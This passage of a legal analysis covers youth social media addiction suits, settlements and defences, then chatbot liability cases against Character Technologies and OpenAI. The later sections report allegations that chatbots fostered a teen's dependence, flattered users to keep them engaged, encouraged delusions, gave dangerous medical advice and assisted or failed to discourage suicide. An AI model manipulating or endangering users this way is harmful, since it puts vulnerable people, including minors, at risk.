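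The last two plaintiffs, S.J. and K.D.B., were 16 and 18. They said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9, and blamed features including autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits. Both claimed heavy use had contributed to depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The design theory would have been hard to apply to the eating disorders, because autoplay is a much more plausible cause of lost sleep.

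Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on October 30, two days after jury selection began (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). The plaintiffs had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. By November 2, Snap was finalizing a settlement (Claims Journal, *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2026).

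The terms are confidential, so outsiders can learn little from these agreements about what the remaining cases are worth. A company may settle because it fears losing, or because a trial would cost more than the settlement and put its executives back on the witness stand. Settling also avoids another verdict that it might have to appeal. K.G.M.'s case is still the only one in the California proceeding where an appeals court can review Kuhl's theory with a full trial record.

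### New Mexico and the penalty for misleading the public

New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law and did not have to explain how any one child became ill. It argued that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, the same month as K.G.M.'s verdict, a jury found thousands of violations, each counted separately toward a $375 million penalty, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

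New Mexico's sum was larger mostly because its jury counted violations, whereas K.G.M.'s jury had to put a value on one person's injuries. The larger sum therefore doesn't show that the state had better evidence that infinite scroll or autoplay makes children ill.

A state can also get around Section 230 by alleging concealment. Predators' messages are third-party content, and Kuhl had held that the statute barred claims over a company's failure to remove child sexual abuse material. But Meta is the speaker when it tells parents that its platforms are safe, so a state can argue that the statement was misleading without asking a court to hold Meta responsible for any user's message.

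In early August, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people. He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

These orders are more vulnerable to the federal defenses than the jury's penalty is. A damages award lets the company decide what to change, but a court-ordered cap on a teenager's hours directly limits how much of other people's speech she can see on the platform. For a similar reason, Gonzalez Rogers barred a claim over missing default time limits in 2023. New Mexico can answer that the cap applies regardless of what the teenager is watching, which would also help it argue for a more lenient First Amendment test.

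In October, a judge ordered Meta to pay a larger New Mexico penalty of $25 billion. Claims Journal reported that the order followed a jury's finding that Meta had misled Facebook users about data privacy and the company's handling of hate speech, so the penalty has little to do with addictive design.

### The states' case over Meta's denials

The 29 states suing Meta in federal court accused it of deceiving the public about its platforms, using unfair design practices, and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on June 29 by Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed all three kinds of claim to go to trial.

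The deception claim is the clearest example of how changing the legal theory can avoid the problem of separating design from content. In 2021 Mosseri told Congress, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." If entertaining posts were the only reason teenagers could not put Instagram down, K.G.M. would have had trouble winning a design claim, but a state could still argue that Mosseri's denial was misleading.

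Meta argued that social media addiction is not an established diagnosis, so its denials could not be false. Gonzalez Rogers thought an ordinary listener might understand the denials to mean that Meta had not designed its platforms to make teenagers use them compulsively and to their detriment. If the evidence showed that Meta had designed them that way, a jury could find the denials false even without an established diagnosis.

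The states also had evidence of what Meta's leaders knew. At his deposition, Zuckerberg agreed that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. One employee had written that "IG is a drug" and that Mosseri did not want to hear it. This is weak evidence of Instagram's effect on the brain but better evidence that someone had raised the concern with Mosseri before he testified, if the states could show when they spoke.

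Deception claims raise separate First Amendment problems. Meta argued that some of its statements were opinions on a public controversy and that the Constitution protected what its executives told Congress. Gonzalez Rogers answered that misleading commercial speech has no such protection, and left for trial the question of whether the opinions were commercial. She also found evidence that Meta had spread the statements it made to lawmakers among the wider public, and said it could not make them immune by "simultaneously repeating them to Congress".

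The unfairness claim was closer to K.G.M.'s, but the states would have had much less to base it on. Section 230 had already ruled out infinite scroll and limited the claim to three kinds of feature: filters that alter a user's appearance, tools for limiting time on the platforms, and Instagram's function for keeping multiple accounts.

They could still challenge Meta's time-limit tools. An internal document suggested that features such as Take a Break served as "proof points" but "weren't effective at reducing behaviors". At K.G.M.'s trial, Meta and YouTube pointed to such tools as evidence that families could control use. If Meta knew the tools did little, offering them could itself mislead parents.

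Meta argued that the states had failed to separate the harm done by these features from the harm done by social media in general. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument, citing her earlier rulings. The states therefore had enough evidence for trial, though they would still have had to persuade the factfinder that a short list of features caused the harm.

The third claim concerned the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. Meta maintained that the notice and consent rules did not apply to it, so nobody disputed that it had not followed them. The states replied with an internal document containing a count of about 5 million monthly Facebook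 web visitors under 13 in the United States.

COPPA would have fit some of the facts of K.G.M.'s case, since she joined Instagram at 9. A federal appeals panel later held in *Doe v. Facebook* that Section 230 barred a claim that Meta should have verified users' ages. COPPA, a privacy law, applies to young children's accounts by regulating what Meta does with their data rather than whom it lets post.

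The states also wanted Meta to give up its profits, a remedy that does not require them to put a dollar value on any child's suffering. At a pretrial hearing, Gonzalez Rogers called the states' proposed $1.4 trillion penalty "unreasonable" and said Meta's figure of $4 million was "not even a slap on the hand", according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*.

### What Meta agreed to in August

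The trial opened on August 18 with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as plaintiffs. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* had described the planned jury as advisory, which means the judge could have disagreed with its findings. On August 26, Meta settled with 48 states for up to $18 billion, ABC News reported. The deal also ended a separate trial in Tennessee. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too lenient.

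Meta also agreed to change its platforms. The measures include a two-hour daily limit on Instagram and nighttime blocks for teenagers, according to WDRB's *Kentucky, Indiana AGs announce $17B settlement with Meta*. In 2023, the plaintiffs in K.G.M.'s proceeding had asked for similar limits on sessions and on use at certain hours.

A company can accept these limits in a settlement even though Section 230 might have prevented a court from imposing some of them. The settlement may therefore do more than K.G.M.'s verdict to change how teenagers use Instagram. It has almost no value as precedent, because it decided none of the disputed questions about design, content and addiction.

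### A plaintiff that never opened the apps

Breathitt County School District in Kentucky sued Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner for negligence and public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed both claims to go to trial in its *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*. The companies settled with the district in May 2026, so the first federal school district trial did not take place.

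K.G.M. had to show that the platforms' design harmed her, but a school district has to show both that the design harmed its students and that their problems then cost it money. Those costs are also harder to separate from the content on the platforms. If two students fight over an insult on Instagram, the school has to deal with the fight, but it is hard to blame infinite scroll for the insult. Kuhl dismissed the school districts' suits in her own court partly because Section 230 barred them from recovering for harm caused by publishing.

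A district that claims a burden across its schools needs evidence about many students, so the small average effects in the research are a bigger problem for it than they were for K.G.M. But it can rely on patterns in a whole student body and does not have to separate one girl's anxiety from her family life.

### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

All these cases involve platforms that mostly carry other people's words, whereas a chatbot composes its own replies. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Character Technologies' app lets users talk to AI characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on the characters and that the company had designed them to seem human.

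In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the case proceed, including the product liability and negligence claims. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself and not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a lack of proper age checks and the absence of a way for users to exclude indecent material.

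The distinction resembles the one in *Winter*, the mushroom guide case, between a book and the ideas in it. It also raises the problem of separating design from content in a new setting. Garcia could argue that the company should have kept a child away from sexual conversations, but the missing age check was dangerous because of those conversations. Conway accepted that a boy harmed by what a character told him could still have a claim about the design that made the exchange possible.

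In its motion to dismiss, Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230, arguing that it protects users' right to receive the characters' messages. Conway let the company raise that right but said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either ruling.

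### Where chatbot plaintiffs have an easier case

Section 230 protects a company only for information that someone else provides, and the statute counts anyone responsible for creating information "in whole or in part" as a provider of it. A chatbot's maker seems to fit this definition, because its system produces the words. The maker could argue that the system learned from other people's writing and responds to what the user types. That argument is stronger when the chatbot quotes a web page than when it composes a new message.

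Plaintiffs who sue over a chatbot can therefore say openly that a particular reply harmed them without giving the company a strong Section 230 defense. K.G.M., by contrast, had to argue that autoplay harmed her regardless of what the videos showed.

The difference is especially clear for social rewards. Likes on Instagram come from other users, which is why *Doe 1 v. Meta* threatens that part of K.G.M.'s claim. When a chatbot flatters a user to keep the conversation going, the reward comes from the chatbot.

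Product liability also fits chatbots better than social media in one respect. Kuhl thought the social media companies' alleged conduct was too deliberate to resemble a hidden defect that nobody had anticipated. A chatbot that encourages someone's delusions may be doing what its maker tried to prevent, which is closer to a hidden defect like the exploding bottle. But her other objection, that a feed is not static, applies even more to a chatbot, which writes a new answer for every user.

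A California court may have to choose between these arguments. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide brought strict liability and negligence claims over ChatGPT. Kuhl's ruling that social media platforms are not products does not bind other trial judges. If the product claims failed, the parents could still rely on the general duty of care that she applied to Meta and YouTube.

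### The suits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

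The allegation that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety is similar to the claims that New Mexico and the 29 states made against Meta. It concerns the company's own statements, so Section 230 should matter little, and the states may not have to resolve whether a chatbot is a product. They would still have to identify statements specific enough to be misleading, because a general promise to care about safety is much harder to prove false than a claim that a particular safeguard works.

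The complaints about what ChatGPT tells its users are closer to a design theory, since OpenAI's training and safeguards shape its answers. The medical advice shows why treating those answers as defects is both appealing and difficult. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a drug. The patient resembles the pilots in *Fluor v. Jeppesen*, who relied on a chart that omitted a hill, because he asked a practical question and acted on the answer. But he also resembles the mushroom enthusiasts in *Winter*, who trusted a book and could not bring a product liability claim over its contents. A chatbot can work like the chart or the book, so a court might reach different results for a dosage calculator and a conversation about alternative medicine.

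### The First Amendment and causation

The First Amendment could become a bigger obstacle to chatbot claims as Section 230 becomes a smaller one. Kuhl treated infinite scroll as non-speech because it works the same way whatever the posts contain. But a claim that a chatbot encouraged violence depends on what its messages meant. If a court considers those messages speech, liability for them would look content-based, and the argument for strict scrutiny would be stronger than in K.G.M.'s case.

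The companies have trouble establishing whose speech a chatbot's reply is. Nobody at OpenAI reads or approves a reply before the user sees it. But the company trains its models to follow standards about what they should and should not say, so a chatbot looks more like an expression of editorial judgment than a feed that responds only to a user's clicks does. The companies may be safer relying on the user's right to receive information, which does not depend on who is speaking. Plaintiffs will probably do best by arguing for precautions that leave most conversations unchanged, such as checking ages, warning users or ending an exchange when someone appears to be in danger.

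Causation also remains hard to prove. A person who confides in a chatbot for hours may already be isolated or ill, just as K.G.M. was already living with family conflict. Conversation records can help plaintiffs because they show what the chatbot wrote and how the user responded, and they are much more precise than a memory of watching YouTube for hours. The records can also help the defense. OpenAI answered the Raines' suit by saying that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times. Jurors would have to weigh those messages against the ones his parents blame for his death, and decide whether he would have died anyway.
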